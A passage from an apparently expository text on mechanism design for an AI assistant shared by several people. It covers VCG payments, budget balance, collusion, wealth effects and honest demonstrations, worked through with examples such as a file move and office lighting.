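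A company might instead train one language model for several departments. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each group reports its size and a *reward model*, which gives every possible answer a score. The developer then trains the model to maximise

Σ wᵢ·vᵢ(θ) − D(θ).

Here wᵢ is the size of group i, vᵢ(θ) is the average score the group gives to the answers of model θ, and D(θ) is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Scores can't be negative, and each group's scores must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1, so no group can gain influence by scaling up all its scores.

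Sun and colleagues show that objectives of this kind nearly always give groups a reason to lie if the developer charges nothing. A group that likes every answer equally has no such reason. But a group that likes some answers better than others, and gives even its least favourite a score above 0, can always gain by lowering that score, whatever the other groups report. If its lowest score is already 0, it can still gain by lying under a further condition, which Sun and colleagues argue is very likely to hold when the penalty is smooth and strongly convex. These results assume that the trained model still gives every answer some chance of appearing.

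An adapted VCG charge is meant to remove the incentive to misreport. It is based on how much better the objective would have been for everyone else without group i. The developer includes the penalty in this calculation, although the penalty isn't part of any group's payoff. In an example with two groups of one person each, the initial model gives two answers, A and B, equally often. Group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. The penalty here is half the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

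| Group 1's reported score for B | Chance of answer A | Value to group 1 | Charge | Value after charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 27% | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.593 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.533 |

The lie raises the model's value to group 1 by 0.116 and raises the charge by 0.176.

If the sizes of the groups are public, the training objective largely determines which payments make honesty a dominant strategy. Any two such payment rules for the same objective can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Because reward models can vary continuously, each small change in a report must change the payment by just enough that no group gains by posing as a slightly different one. Together, these small changes determine how the payment differs between any two reports.

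Private group sizes complicate this because sizes are whole numbers and can't change gradually. Sun and colleagues prove that the payment is still unique in the same sense if small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the trained model, as they do with KL and chi-squared penalties. Their proof uses a group that scores every answer equally. This group's size doesn't affect the training, so its payment can't depend on its size either, which links the payments for different sizes. Therefore, no other payment rule that keeps groups honest and never pays them can charge less than the VCG rule.

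To compute the charges exactly, the developer must do one extra training run per group to see what the model would have been without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It can also stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the developer owing money to a group. Small errors in measuring the scores matter less, because if no score is off by more than ε, a group of size wᵢ can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting its reward model.

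The payments were also tested on Llama 2 7B, a small open language model. In one test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. In another, the two groups wanted different things from summaries. Without payments, a group gained both by overstating its size and by exaggerating its differences from the other group. With payments, honesty was best in every case, but the theory already implied this because the developer chose from a fixed list of models and could find the exact best one. It is more informative that such simple lies worked on a real model without payments.

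### Charging for influence over a single answer

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents a method that needs no retraining. Its main example is a chatbot whose answers advertisers pay to influence, but the method works for any group whose members can pay. A model writes M candidate answers y₁, …, y_M, and each participant scores them. The system then draws one at random, with better odds for answers that have a high total score and answers that a *reference model*, which represents the user's interests, would be likely to give. A setting τ determines how much weight the reference model gets.

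Ordinary VCG payments don't work here because their proof of honesty requires the exact best of all possible answers, which nobody can compute. For example, an assistant might overlook the option of scaling back when everyone is honest, but find it when Ana inflates her score for it. If she likes that option, she may gain by inflating. Soumalias and colleagues therefore use a payment that is exact for whichever M candidate answers the model has written. Participants then have no reason to lie even when M is small, and writing more candidates improves the answer.

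With honest scores rᵢ, a participant's expected gain after payment is

τ · log Σⱼ qⱼ · e^(rᵢ(yⱼ)/τ)

where qⱼ is the probability that the system would have drawn candidate yⱼ if this participant had stayed away. Someone who scores every answer at 0 gains exactly 0, so people can't profit just by signing up. Participants who dislike the candidates can still lose, as Chloe does in the file move.

In 1,250 simulated cases with two advertisers each, generating 20 candidates gave results close to the estimated best and took about as much computation as five ordinary queries. Getting these results required giving the model that generated the candidates information about what the advertisers sold. Without that information, extra candidates didn't benefit the advertisers.

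### Decisions taken in sequence

A shared assistant's choice today often affects what it can do for people tomorrow. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the VCG charge to this case. In every period, people report what they currently know about their own present and future payoffs. The assistant then takes the action that maximises the expected total from now on, with each later period counting δ times as much as the one before. Each person pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others today, plus δ times the loss it causes in the others' expected future payoffs.

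Suppose the assistant can run one job per period. Ana's job is worth 10, Ben's 6 and Chloe's 4, and each period of delay takes 10% off a job's remaining value. The assistant runs Ana's job first, which makes the others wait one period longer. This costs Ben 0.6 and Chloe 0.36, so Ana pays 0.96. Ben pays 0.4 in the next period for delaying Chloe, and Chloe pays nothing. If the assistant could only ever run one job, Ana would owe 6, because Ben would lose the full value of his job.

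The guarantee of honesty is weaker over a series of decisions than in a single one. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that honest reporting is best for each person in every period if everyone else is honest too, whatever the others currently know. They also assume that one person's information reveals nothing about anyone else's payoffs, which rules out Chloe's discovery about the corrupted files. The assistant must also know how likely each person's wishes are to change, and in what way, because it has to charge people today for losses their colleagues will suffer later.

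## Where the payments stop working

With VCG payments, nobody can gain by lying alone, but if the money leaves the group, the file move leaves the team worse off than if the assistant had never started it. Continuing is worth 4 to Ana, 3 to Ben and −5 to Chloe, so the assistant correctly continues, and the group gains 2 before payments. Ana then pays 2 and Ben pays 1, which leaves the group at −1, while a shutdown with no charges would have left it at 0. The result is worse if Chloe would lose 9. The assistant correctly stops, but Chloe pays 7 and the group ends up at −7, although finishing the move without charges would have left it at −2.

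### Why the money can't simply go back

Suppose the assistant splits the 3 it collects equally, so that everyone gets 1 back. Chloe's report now affects her refund, because it determines what Ana and Ben pay. If she reports −6.9, the move still goes ahead, but Ana's charge rises to 3.9, Ben's rises to 2.9, and Chloe's refund rises from 1 to about 2.27. Ana can also raise her refund, from 1 to about 1.63, by reporting 2.1 instead of 4, which raises Ben's charge from 1 to 2.9.

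A cleverer way of sharing the money can't fix this in general. Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that no strategyproof rule can always pick the best plan and also have payments that always add up to zero, if people may attach any values to the plans. Two people are enough to see why. Suppose Ana and Ben would each either gain 1 or lose 1 from a project, and let W be the sum of their values if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Under a VCG-type rule, Ana's payoff is W minus an amount h_A that depends only on Ben's report, and Ben's payoff is W minus an amount h_B that depends only on Ana's. Together they get 2W − h_A − h_B. If no money enters or leaves, they must get W, so in every case

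h_A + h_B = W.

This can be summed over the two cases where both gain or both lose, and again over the two cases where one gains and the other loses. Both totals contain the same four numbers, h_A for each of Ben's possible reports and h_B for each of Ana's, so they must be equal. But W is 2 when both gain and 0 in the other three cases, so the first total is 2 and the second is 0.

The proof covers only payments of this form, but as long as people's possible values vary smoothly, every strategyproof rule that picks the best plan has such payments. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* cites Holmström (1979) for this result.

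The office lights are a rare exception. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit Groves and Loeb with showing that payments can balance for three or more people when each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. Ana wants the lights at 20, Ben at 30 and Chloe at 70, and the honest average of 40 minimises their total squared distance. Suppose each would pay 0.3 pence to avoid one unit of squared distance. The assistant can charge each person for the discomfort of the other two, minus an amount that depends only on how far apart those two people's ideals are:

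charge in pence = 0.3 × (the others' squared distances) − 0.2 × (gap between the others' ideals)².

Chloe then pays £1.30, Ben receives £1.10 and Ana receives 20p, so nothing is left over. If Chloe claimed to want 100, the lights would go to 50 and her discomfort would fall by £1.50, but her charge would rise by £2.40. For this team, balanced payments therefore remove the incentive to exaggerate that averaging creates. Laffont and Maskin show that the same method fails for two people, and for several other kinds of preferences. They conjecture that quadratic preferences are the only interesting case where it works.

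### Rebates and other ways to keep the money

Most decisions don't have this convenient shape, so economists have looked for ways to return part of the money. Cavallo's rule gives each of n people a rebate of

(the least that VCG could collect, given the others' reports) / n.

This minimum covers everything the person could have reported, so nobody can influence their own rebate. The rebates also can't add up to more than the assistant collects.

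Redistribution schemes return much of the money when people compete for one thing. Suppose the assistant can run only one job, worth 10 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 4 to Chloe. Ana wins and pays 6. Ana and Ben each get back about 1.33 and Chloe gets 2, so only about 1.33 of the 6 leaves the group. In Cavallo's example with four people, 81% of the money goes back, and the unreturned amount shrinks towards zero as the number of competitors grows.

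In the file move, the same rule returns nothing. Given Ben's 3 and Chloe's −5, Ana could have reported −10. The assistant would then have stopped the move even if it had ignored any one person's report, so nobody would have paid, and Ana's rebate, a third of that total, is zero. Ben and Chloe could also have made reports that brought the total payments to zero, so they get no rebate either. Cavallo proves that if people's values are completely unrestricted, any rebate requires giving up at least one of honesty, the best decision, the guarantee against a deficit and the guarantee that taking part never hurts anyone.

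Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues give up the last of these guarantees in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*. In their model, a group decides whether to spend a known sum on a shared project, and keeps the money if it doesn't. With three people, plain VCG can leave the group with only a third of the value of the best decision. The researchers found a payment rule that always leaves at least two thirds, and proved that no rule with the same kind of guarantee does better.

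Suppose a project costs 15, or 5 each, and is worth 15 to Ana and nothing to Ben or Chloe. The group is indifferent, and the assistant doesn't go ahead. Plain VCG collects a total of 10 from Ben and Chloe, while the improved rule collects a total of 5. But the improved rule is built for the worst case and can collect more than plain VCG in other cases. The file move, for example, corresponds to a project that costs 15 and is worth 9, 8 and 0, for which the improved rule would collect about 4.2 and plain VCG would collect 3.

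Another option is to balance the budget exactly and accept some bad decisions. The assistant picks one person in advance, ignores that person's report and gives them everything the others pay. Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, call this person a *sink*. They prove that a balanced, strategyproof rule that treats all plans alike and doesn't use chance must have a sink. The theorem can't apply to two plans, because a majority vote then uses everybody's report and moves no money. With three or more plans, it strengthens Green and Laffont's result by showing that such a rule must ignore somebody's report.

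Drawing the sink at random is fairer, and in the file move it wastes much less than VCG. If Chloe is the sink, only Ana's and Ben's reports count, so the assistant continues and nobody pays. If Ana is the sink, only Ben's 3 and Chloe's −5 count, so the assistant stops and Chloe pays Ana 3. If Ben is the sink, the assistant also stops, and Chloe pays Ben 4.

| Rule | Group total if Chloe would lose 5 | Group total if Chloe would lose 9 |
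|---|---|---|
| VCG, and the money leaves the group | −1 | −7 |
| Random sink | 0.67 on average | −0.67 on average |
| Best decision without charges | 2 | 0 |

If both cases are equally likely, the random sink gives the group an average of 0, no better than a vote. It does better in large groups, where ignoring one report rarely matters. Nath and Sandholm prove that in a group of n people, the worst-case loss per person shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In tests on real data from two applications, the loss under a simple random rule was between 1/5 and 1/100 of the worst case.

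Ideally, the payments go to someone with no stake in the decision. If David keeps no files on the old system, the assistant can ignore his preferences without making the decision worse and give him the 3, and the four of them lose nothing. But David would then profit whenever his colleagues disagree, so he should not decide what the assistant proposes. The same goes for the company that sells the assistant.

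### Balancing the budget with expected payments

The *expected-externality* rule, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and, separately, Arrow published in 1979, achieves both the best decision and a balanced budget. It pays people for the effect their report would have on average, rather than charging them for its actual effect, and the others cover the cost. The assistant and the whole team must therefore agree in advance on how likely each set of preferences is.

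Suppose everyone knows that Ben gains 3, that Ana gains 4 or 8 with equal probability, and that Chloe loses 5 or 9 with equal probability. The assistant should stop the move only if Ana gains 4 and Chloe loses 9. If Chloe reports −5, the move always goes ahead, and Ana and Ben together gain 9 on average. If she reports −9, it goes ahead only when Ana gains 8, and they gain 5.5 on average. The assistant therefore pays Chloe 3.5 more for reporting −5 than for reporting −9, and takes the money from Ana and Ben.

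If Chloe would lose 5 from the move, she gets −5 + 3.5 = −1.5 by reporting honestly. Claiming a loss of 9 would stop the move half the time and leave her with −2.5 on average, so she is honest. If she would lose 9, she gets −4.5 by reporting honestly and −5.5 by understating her loss, so she is honest then too.

But if Ana mentions over lunch that she gains only 4, Chloe knows that a report of −9 will stop the move. If Chloe would lose 5 from the move, that lie gives her 0, while honesty still gives her −1.5. Honest reporting was best given what she expected Ana to say, but it was never a dominant strategy. Colleagues who talk to each other will often have this kind of information.

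An assistant that serves the same people for months could estimate these probabilities from their past reports, but Cavallo warns that this can itself create serious incentive problems. Chloe might exaggerate today so that the assistant expects larger losses from her next month.

### Lying together

The proof that VCG makes people honest covers only lies by one person at a time. Suppose the move is worth 4 to Ana, 3 to Ben, −2 to Chloe and −1 to David. If everyone is honest, the sum is 4 and the move goes ahead. If only Chloe lies and reports −20, she has to pay 6 to avoid a loss of 2. But if David also reports −20, the assistant would reject the move even without Chloe's report, and even without David's, so neither is pivotal and neither pays.

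| Reports | Sum | Decision | Chloe pays | David pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4 | Continue | 0 | 0 |
| Only Chloe reports −20 | −14 | Shut down | 6 | 0 |
| Chloe and David each report −20 | −33 | Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| They do this, and Ana and Ben each report 20 | 0 | Shut down | 20 | 20 |

Chloe and David gain 3 between them and the group loses 4. Neither gains by backing out, but each has to trust the other, because if Chloe reported her true value of −2, David would be pivotal and owe 5. The plan is much riskier if Ana and Ben might be doing the same, as the last row shows.

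Somebody with two accounts can manipulate the payments without an accomplice. In the original file move with three people, Chloe could report −20 from each account and get the shutdown without paying. Verified identities would prevent that, but they wouldn't prevent an agreement between two real colleagues.

Laffont and Maskin cite a proof by Green and Laffont that, for yes-or-no decisions, no other choice of payments stops groups from gaining by lying. If a rule is strategyproof, always makes the best decision and allows any preferences, even a single coordinated group can sometimes gain this way. Laffont and Maskin prove similar results for decisions on a continuous scale, where one pair is enough to make the rule fail.

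Green and Laffont's best reply to the problem of collusion applies to large populations. They showed that a small group in a large population has very little chance of gaining much per person, so it won't organise if doing so takes effort. A large group has trouble getting its members to stick to the plan. This argument works for a city voting on a bridge, but much less well for a team of four who share an office.

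Collusion can also recover some of the loss the charges cause. Laffont and Maskin show that a rule that always picks the best plan is safe from an agreement by the whole group only if its payments balance. The payments in the original file move don't balance. If Chloe reports 0 instead of −5, the move still goes ahead, and Ana and Ben save the 3 they would have paid. They can give her half of it, which leaves all three better off, though she could ask for more.

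### Colleagues with different amounts of money

Even when everyone is honest and nobody colludes, VCG maximises what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have.

Suppose we could measure how much the move matters to each person's life, and that it is worth 6 to Ana, 6 to Ben and −2 to Chloe. On the same scale, a pound is worth 1 to Ana and to Ben but only 0.1 to Chloe, who is much richer. Ana and Ben would each pay up to £6 for the move, and Chloe would pay up to £20 to avoid it. The assistant adds these amounts, gets −£8 and rejects the move. Chloe pays £12, which is worth 1.2 to her, and avoids a loss of 2. Ana and Ben together miss out on a benefit of 12 because Chloe, who finds the new system only mildly annoying, is rich enough to outweigh them in pounds.

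Chloe's £12 is exactly enough to compensate Ana and Ben, as an economist might point out in the usual defence of counting in money. With £6 each, they would be as well off as with the move. But because of the budget problem, the assistant can't give them the money under this rule without also giving them a new reason to lie. If it split Chloe's payment between them, Ana could report £13 instead of £6. The move still wouldn't happen, but Chloe would pay £19 and Ana would get £9.50.

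Fickinger and colleagues raise the same doubt about voting schemes in which people pay to express how strongly they feel. They point out that utility is hard to connect to willingness to pay, especially when wealth is unequal. They don't consider payments between the users and the assistant in their own model.

If the assistant knows how wealthy people are, it can correct for this and still give them a reason to report honestly, by counting each of Chloe's pounds as 10p. The weighted sum is then 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 and the move goes ahead. The charge has to change as well, so a shutdown would now cost Chloe £120, far more than the £20 it is worth to her. This works only if the weights are fixed before anyone reports and don't depend on what people say. If the assistant set the weights by asking people about their income, they would have a reason to lie about that too.

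The VCG proof assumes a currency whose value is the same whatever the assistant decides, so it doesn't apply to the seemingly simpler system of giving everyone the same monthly allowance of tokens. If tokens are worthless after the decision, charging them deters no one, and everyone exaggerates as much as the system allows. If people can save tokens for later decisions, a token's value depends on what comes up later and on who else has saved theirs. A token system might still work reasonably well for a team that makes many similar decisions, but that would require separate evidence.

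### Protecting the worst-off

If there are three or more plans and people may attach any values to them, Roberts's theorem also rules out using payments to protect whoever does worst. The only rules left are those that Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan call weighted VCG in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*.

The conflict appears in a small case where Ben's and Chloe's reports stay the same and Ana's values are one of two possible lists.

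| Plan | Ana's first list | Ana's second list | Lower of Ben's and Chloe's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Scale back | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first list, the worst-off person gets 1 if the assistant continues and 3 if it scales back, so it scales back. With the second list, the worst-off person gets 4 from continuing and 3 from scaling back, so it continues.

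Ana's payment can depend on her own report only through the plan the assistant chooses. Otherwise she would pick whichever report led to the same plan at a lower price. Let d be the extra amount she pays for scaling back rather than continuing. If the first list is true, she must prefer scaling back, which requires 5 − d ≥ 1, so d is at most 4. If the second list is true, she must prefer continuing, which requires 5 ≥ 10 − d, so d is at least 5, and no payment satisfies both conditions.

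Ana's preference for scaling back over continuing grew from 4 to 5, but in response the assistant moved away from scaling back. This was reasonable, because Ana was no longer the worst-off person. But a payment rule can only let people buy more of what they want, so it can't take something away from Ana on the grounds that she is no longer badly off.

The conflict disappears in a yes-or-no decision where stopping leaves everyone at 0. The assistant should then continue only if nobody would lose, so one shutdown request is enough to stop it. This rule is strategyproof and needs no payments. Its drawback is that Chloe's loss of 5 outweighs any gain to the others. When there are more plans to choose from, a designer who wants to protect people can still give a fixed bonus to plans known to be gentle, or a fixed extra weight to somebody known to be vulnerable. Roberts's theorem permits both,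 because neither depends on who turns out to be worst off.

### Shutdown requests that warn of danger

So far each person's report has concerned only their own payoff, but a warning also contains information about other people's payoffs. Payments can still work in the simplest case. Suppose the move would normally be worth 4 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 2 to Chloe, but it may damage files at a cost of s to each of them, and only Chloe knows s. The group gets 9 − 3s from continuing, so the assistant should stop if s is above 3. Chloe herself gets 2 − s from continuing. If the assistant charges her 1 for a shutdown, she buys it when 2 − s is below −1, which is exactly when s is above 3.

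Now suppose Chloe might also simply dislike the new system, and only she knows whether she does.

| What Chloe knows | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Group | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The files are safe, but she dislikes the system by 4 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 5 | Continue |
| The move damages files, at a cost of 4 to each person | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | Shut down |

No price separates the complaint from the warning, because Chloe's own stake is −2 in both cases. She buys the shutdown in both if the price is below 2 and in neither if it is above 2. At exactly 2 she is indifferent and might as well tell the truth, but then a dislike of 4.1 would be enough to make her stop a useful project.

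The general difficulty, as Bikhchandani explains it, is that a person cares about everything they know while the others care about only part of it, so no single number can summarise the information for everybody. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed in 2001 that when people each hold several pieces of independent private information that affect the others' payoffs, payments generally can't lead them to the best decision.

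*The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves a harsher result about rules that make honesty best for each person whatever the others know, as long as the others are honest too. This condition is weaker than requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy. Even so, apart from special cases, the only deterministic rules that meet it always choose the same plan. A shared assistant following such a rule would either ignore every warning or never start the move.

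The "special cases" include everything that VCG handles well, because decisions where each person's preferences depend only on their own information are special in this mathematical sense. Such decisions may be quite common in practice. Preferences about office lights or meeting times nearly fit this description. Requests to stop something dangerous don't, and these requests matter most for an assistant that can do real damage.

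*Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example where a stricter condition fails but a weaker one can be met, under which honesty only has to be best given what the procedure itself reveals about the others. Checking the facts seems more promising for a team. Suppose the assistant charges Chloe 3 for a shutdown, inspects the files afterwards and refunds her if it finds damage. If she merely dislikes the system, she would pay 3 to avoid a loss of 2, so she keeps quiet. If the files are being damaged, the shutdown costs her nothing and she asks for it. This depends on the inspection being reliable, and it is much harder to check a warning about something that would have happened only if the assistant had continued.

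### What people do in the laboratory

Even where the theory fully applies, people often don't report honestly. Laboratory experiments usually test the yes-or-no version of VCG, which economists call the *pivotal mechanism*. Experimenters tell each participant what a project is worth to them, collect reports and pay out real money according to the mechanism's rule.

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) tested the pivot process with groups of five or ten people in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*. Participants knew what the good was worth to them but not to the others, and received only an explanation of the rule. Fewer than 10% of their reports were honest, according to a review by Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. Attiyeh and colleagues found the failure more costly than they had expected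 and couldn't explain it.

A likely reason is that honesty is only just the best choice. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) point out that in any particular situation, some other report does equally well. If Ana and Ben report 4 and 3, Chloe gets the same result from every report above −7, so experience gives her little reason to settle on the honest report of −5. Mori and Kawagoe compared three conditions. Results were poor when participants had only the rule to go on. Reports were closer to the truth when participants experienced many different values for the project. Honest reporting also rose significantly when participants had detailed payoff tables instead. Homma and colleagues put the increase from tables at 16% to 47%.

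An assistant could easily produce such a table for every decision, so the lower figures may understate how often its users would report truthfully. But even with tables, more than half of the reports were false.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) add that many strategyproof rules have bad Nash equilibria as well as the honest one. The deal between Chloe and David is an example, and two people could also end up in the same equilibrium without any agreement. Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2003), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested whether this matters by comparing a strategyproof rule that had many equilibria with one that had only one. Participants, who played in pairs and worked from payoff tables, chose their dominant strategy significantly more often under the rule with one equilibrium.

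That rule was a VCG-type rule for single-peaked preferences, which fits the office lights. Every false report about the lights shifts the setting a little and leaves the person who made it strictly worse off than an honest report would. The lights are a promising case for payments for this reason and because the budget can balance when there are three or more people.

Homma and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with voluntary contributions, in which two people each offer an amount and the project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to the first person and 13 to the second, and both knew these values. Participants got more of the available surplus from voluntary contributions. The pivotal mechanism's charges explain part of the difference. Each person pays half the cost, and the second also pays a charge of 1. If both report honestly, the pair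 keeps 1 of the surplus of 2, and the first person ends up worse off than without the project.

Homma and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Healy in which VCG did better. Groups of five chose how much of a shared good to buy, and VCG was the most efficient of the five rules Healy tested. As with the lights, small changes in a report affected the outcome.

Another remedy, proposed by the economist Shengwu Li in 2017, is to make honesty easier to recognise. He calls a rule *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a person could depart from the honest strategy, the best they could get by departing is no better than the worst they could get by staying honest. An auction with a rising price has this property. Suppose people are competing for the assistant's only free slot, which is worth 6 to Ben, and the price has reached 5. If Ben leaves now, he gets nothing, and if he stays in until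 the price reaches 6, the worst that can happen is that he still gets nothing, so he doesn't need to think about anybody else. With sealed bids the honest choice is the same, but he has to reason about bids he can't see. In Li's experiments, people followed the best strategy significantly more often when it was obvious.

In the file move, the assistant could make Chloe's choice just as easy by offering her a shutdown at a price of 7, which she could accept or refuse. But the price comes from Ana's and Ben's reports, and they would still have to work out why they shouldn't exaggerate.

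## Learning from actions that are costly to fake

VCG payments charge people for influencing the assistant, but a false demonstration already has a downside for the person giving it, such as the time Ana spends cleaning desks to mislead the robot. In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proposed relying on this downside to discourage misreporting. In their *collegial mechanism*, the assistant learns from actions whose direct consequences matter so much to the people taking them that faking would leave them worse off.

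### How much the direct consequences must matter

In the December paper, person i's payoff is

β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τ_R)]

Here τᵢ is the person's own demonstration, Rᵢ(τᵢ) is the reward they get directly from it, and τ_R is what the robot does afterwards. The weight β corresponds to the earlier α, with α = β/(1 + β). If each person demonstrates a task once and the robot then does it K times, β is 1/K.

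Fickinger and colleagues state two bounds. If all rewards are whole numbers, every learning method is straightforward when

β > M

where M is the highest reward anyone can get from a single action. If rewards can be fractions, the condition is

β > M/γ

γ is the smallest gap, across everyone in the group, between a person's highest reward for a single action and their next-highest.

When a demonstration consists of one action, a person who picks anything other than a favourite gives up at least γ, which counts β times. Faking can gain them at most M, the most that the robot's single action can be worth to them. If M is 10 and γ is 2, any β above 5 makes the loss greater than the possible gain. This holds for every learning method, including badly designed ones, because the gain can't exceed M whatever the robot does.

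The paper states the bounds for demonstrations of any length without proof, but the bounds fail when rewards add up over several steps. Suppose Ana demonstrates for three hours and the robot then works for three hours. An hour on the desks is worth 3 to her, an hour on the kitchen 2, and an idle hour nothing, so M is 3. Under an odd rule, the robot spends all its time on the desks if exactly one of Ana and Ben has included some kitchen work, and otherwise it stays idle. With β = 4, Ana's payoffs are as follows.

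| Ana's demonstration | If Ben shows no kitchen work | If Ben shows some |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours on the desks (honest) | 36 + 0 = 36 | 36 + 9 = 45 |
| Two on the desks, one on the kitchen | 32 + 9 = 41 | 32 + 0 = 32 |

Her best choice depends on Ben even though β is greater than M. One false hour loses her only one unit of direct reward, but it can change all three of the robot's hours. With T steps and whole-number rewards, the bound has to be β > T·M, and T·M is 9 here.

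Another problem with the fractional bound is that two whole demonstrations can be closer in value than any two single actions. If one route through a building earns 10 and then 0, and another earns 5 and then 4.9, γ is 5 but the routes differ by only 0.1. A safe general condition is that β exceeds the most the robot's behaviour could change a person's reward, divided by the least they could lose by giving a demonstration that isn't their best.

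Even that condition doesn't guarantee a dominant strategy when someone's favourite options are tied. Suppose the robot will do whichever of three jobs most people demonstrate, and Ana likes the first two equally. If Ben shows the first job and Chloe the third, Ana should show the first. If Ben shows the second instead, she should show the second. She loses nothing by switching between her two favourites, so she has no dominant strategy however large β is. Ties are common when rewards are whole numbers, and a grid often has many equally good routes. In their July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues avoid this problem by calling people truthful if they always choose one of their best options. That weaker claim still holds, and it is probably the one that matters, since Ana isn't pretending to like anything she doesn't.

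### When a false vote pays

The December paper also examines how much a smaller β helps. Three people choose among three options by plurality (the option with the most votes wins), with ties broken at random. Each person's values for the three options add up to 1.

Let Ana's values be a for her first choice, b for her second and c for her third. If the other two vote for the same option, her vote changes nothing. If one of them votes for her first choice, she should too. A lie can therefore pay only when one of the others backs her second choice and the other backs her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3 on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. With no direct reward, she gains by lying if

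b > 1/3

With β = 1, Ana also gets the direct value of the option she votes for, as if voting for a job meant doing it once herself. Honesty is then worth a + 1/3 and the lie is worth 2b, so she gains by lying if

2b > a + 1/3

If her values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she gains by lying in the first case, because 0.4 is more than 1/3, but not in the second, because 0.8 is less than 0.833.

To find how often this happens, picture all the possible values as points in a triangle. The condition b > 1/3 covers exactly one third of its area, and the condition for β = 1 covers one ninth, as Fickinger and colleagues report. The same geometry gives the share for any β:

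1 / (3(1 + 2β))

| β | Share of possible preferences for which a lie can pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 1/9 | 27.3% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 9 | 1.8% |
| 99 | 0.2% |

The share never reaches zero, because some people will always be nearly indifferent between their first two choices. They also have little to lose by being honest.

These figures count preferences for which a lie would help in *some* situation. Such situations are less common, since they require all three people to have different favourites. If everyone's values are drawn evenly from the triangle, the chance that somebody could gain by lying while the others are honest is about 16% with β = 0 and 7% with β = 1.

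According to the theorem in the July paper, the preferences open to manipulation when people demonstrate are a subset of those open to it when people only announce a choice, and 1/9 of all preferences are manipulable only by announcing. By the calculation above, that share should be 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The December version is correct, because 1/9 is the share that stays manipulable when people demonstrate.

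### Asking for more demonstrations

A designer can raise β by having people act more often before the assistant takes over. The July paper studies this in a *bandit* model, in which people repeatedly choose among a fixed set of options. Each person operates the robot for T turns and gets the reward from each option they choose. The robot then acts once.

Suppose Ana's best option is worth 0.6 and her next best 0.5. Each false turn costs her 0.1, and the robot's final action can't gain her more than 0.6, so she can't profit from more than six false turns. In general, if R is the value of a person's best option and Δ is the gap to the next, a strategy that is honest on less than a share q of the turns is worse than full honesty when

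T > R / ((1 − q)Δ)

This doesn't rule out a single well-placed lie, which would cost Ana only 0.1. The paper therefore has the robot count only the option each person chose most often, and then hold a plurality vote. To change her vote, Ana must now lie on at least half her turns. If nobody values any option at more than C, and everyone's best option beats their next best by more than ε, honesty is best when

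T > 2C/ε

With C = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, 13 turns per person are enough. But the formula applies to a robot that acts only once. If the robot repeats the chosen action 100 times, the possible gain is 100 times as large, and each person needs more than 1,200 turns.

The December paper varies β in the simulated grid described earlier. The first person is always honest, and the second uses the solver to find the demonstration that best serves their own interests. When β is above about 100, the second person does best by being honest, and the robot achieves significantly higher welfare for the two of them.

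The threshold of 100 is specific to this experiment. The solver weighs direct reward against the squared distance between feature counts, which it uses to approximate the robot's behaviour, and these squared distances are large. If a demonstration is 40 steps short of its target on one feature, one more step reduces the squared distance by 40² − 39² = 79. If that step also loses one unit of reward, β must be roughly 100 to outweigh the reduction. The experiment shows that the incentive to lie disappears once the demonstration matters enough, but it doesn't show how much the demonstration would have to matter in an office.

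### What honest demonstrations leave out

An assistant that gets everyone to demonstrate honestly may still choose badly, because an honest demonstration shows only what a person likes best. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three actions, which could be the assistant's three plans.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Scale back | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
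| Shut down | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Scaling back is best for the pair, but neither of them would demonstrate it. The assistant also can't assume that a compromise exists. If Ana valued continuing at 1 and Ben valued shutting down at 1, they would give the same demonstrations as before, but scaling back would be worth nothing to either of them.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. The July paper proves that with one person who always chooses their best option, an assistant can learn that option and then lose nothing. With several people, for some preferences, the loss grows in proportion to the number of times the assistant acts. Here it loses 0.2 each time it continues or shuts down, or 20 over 100 decisions. The more reliably people choose, the less their choices reveal about how strongly they feel. If Ana sometimes slipped and chose scaling back, the assistant could learn something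 from how often she did.

### Drawing out a full ranking

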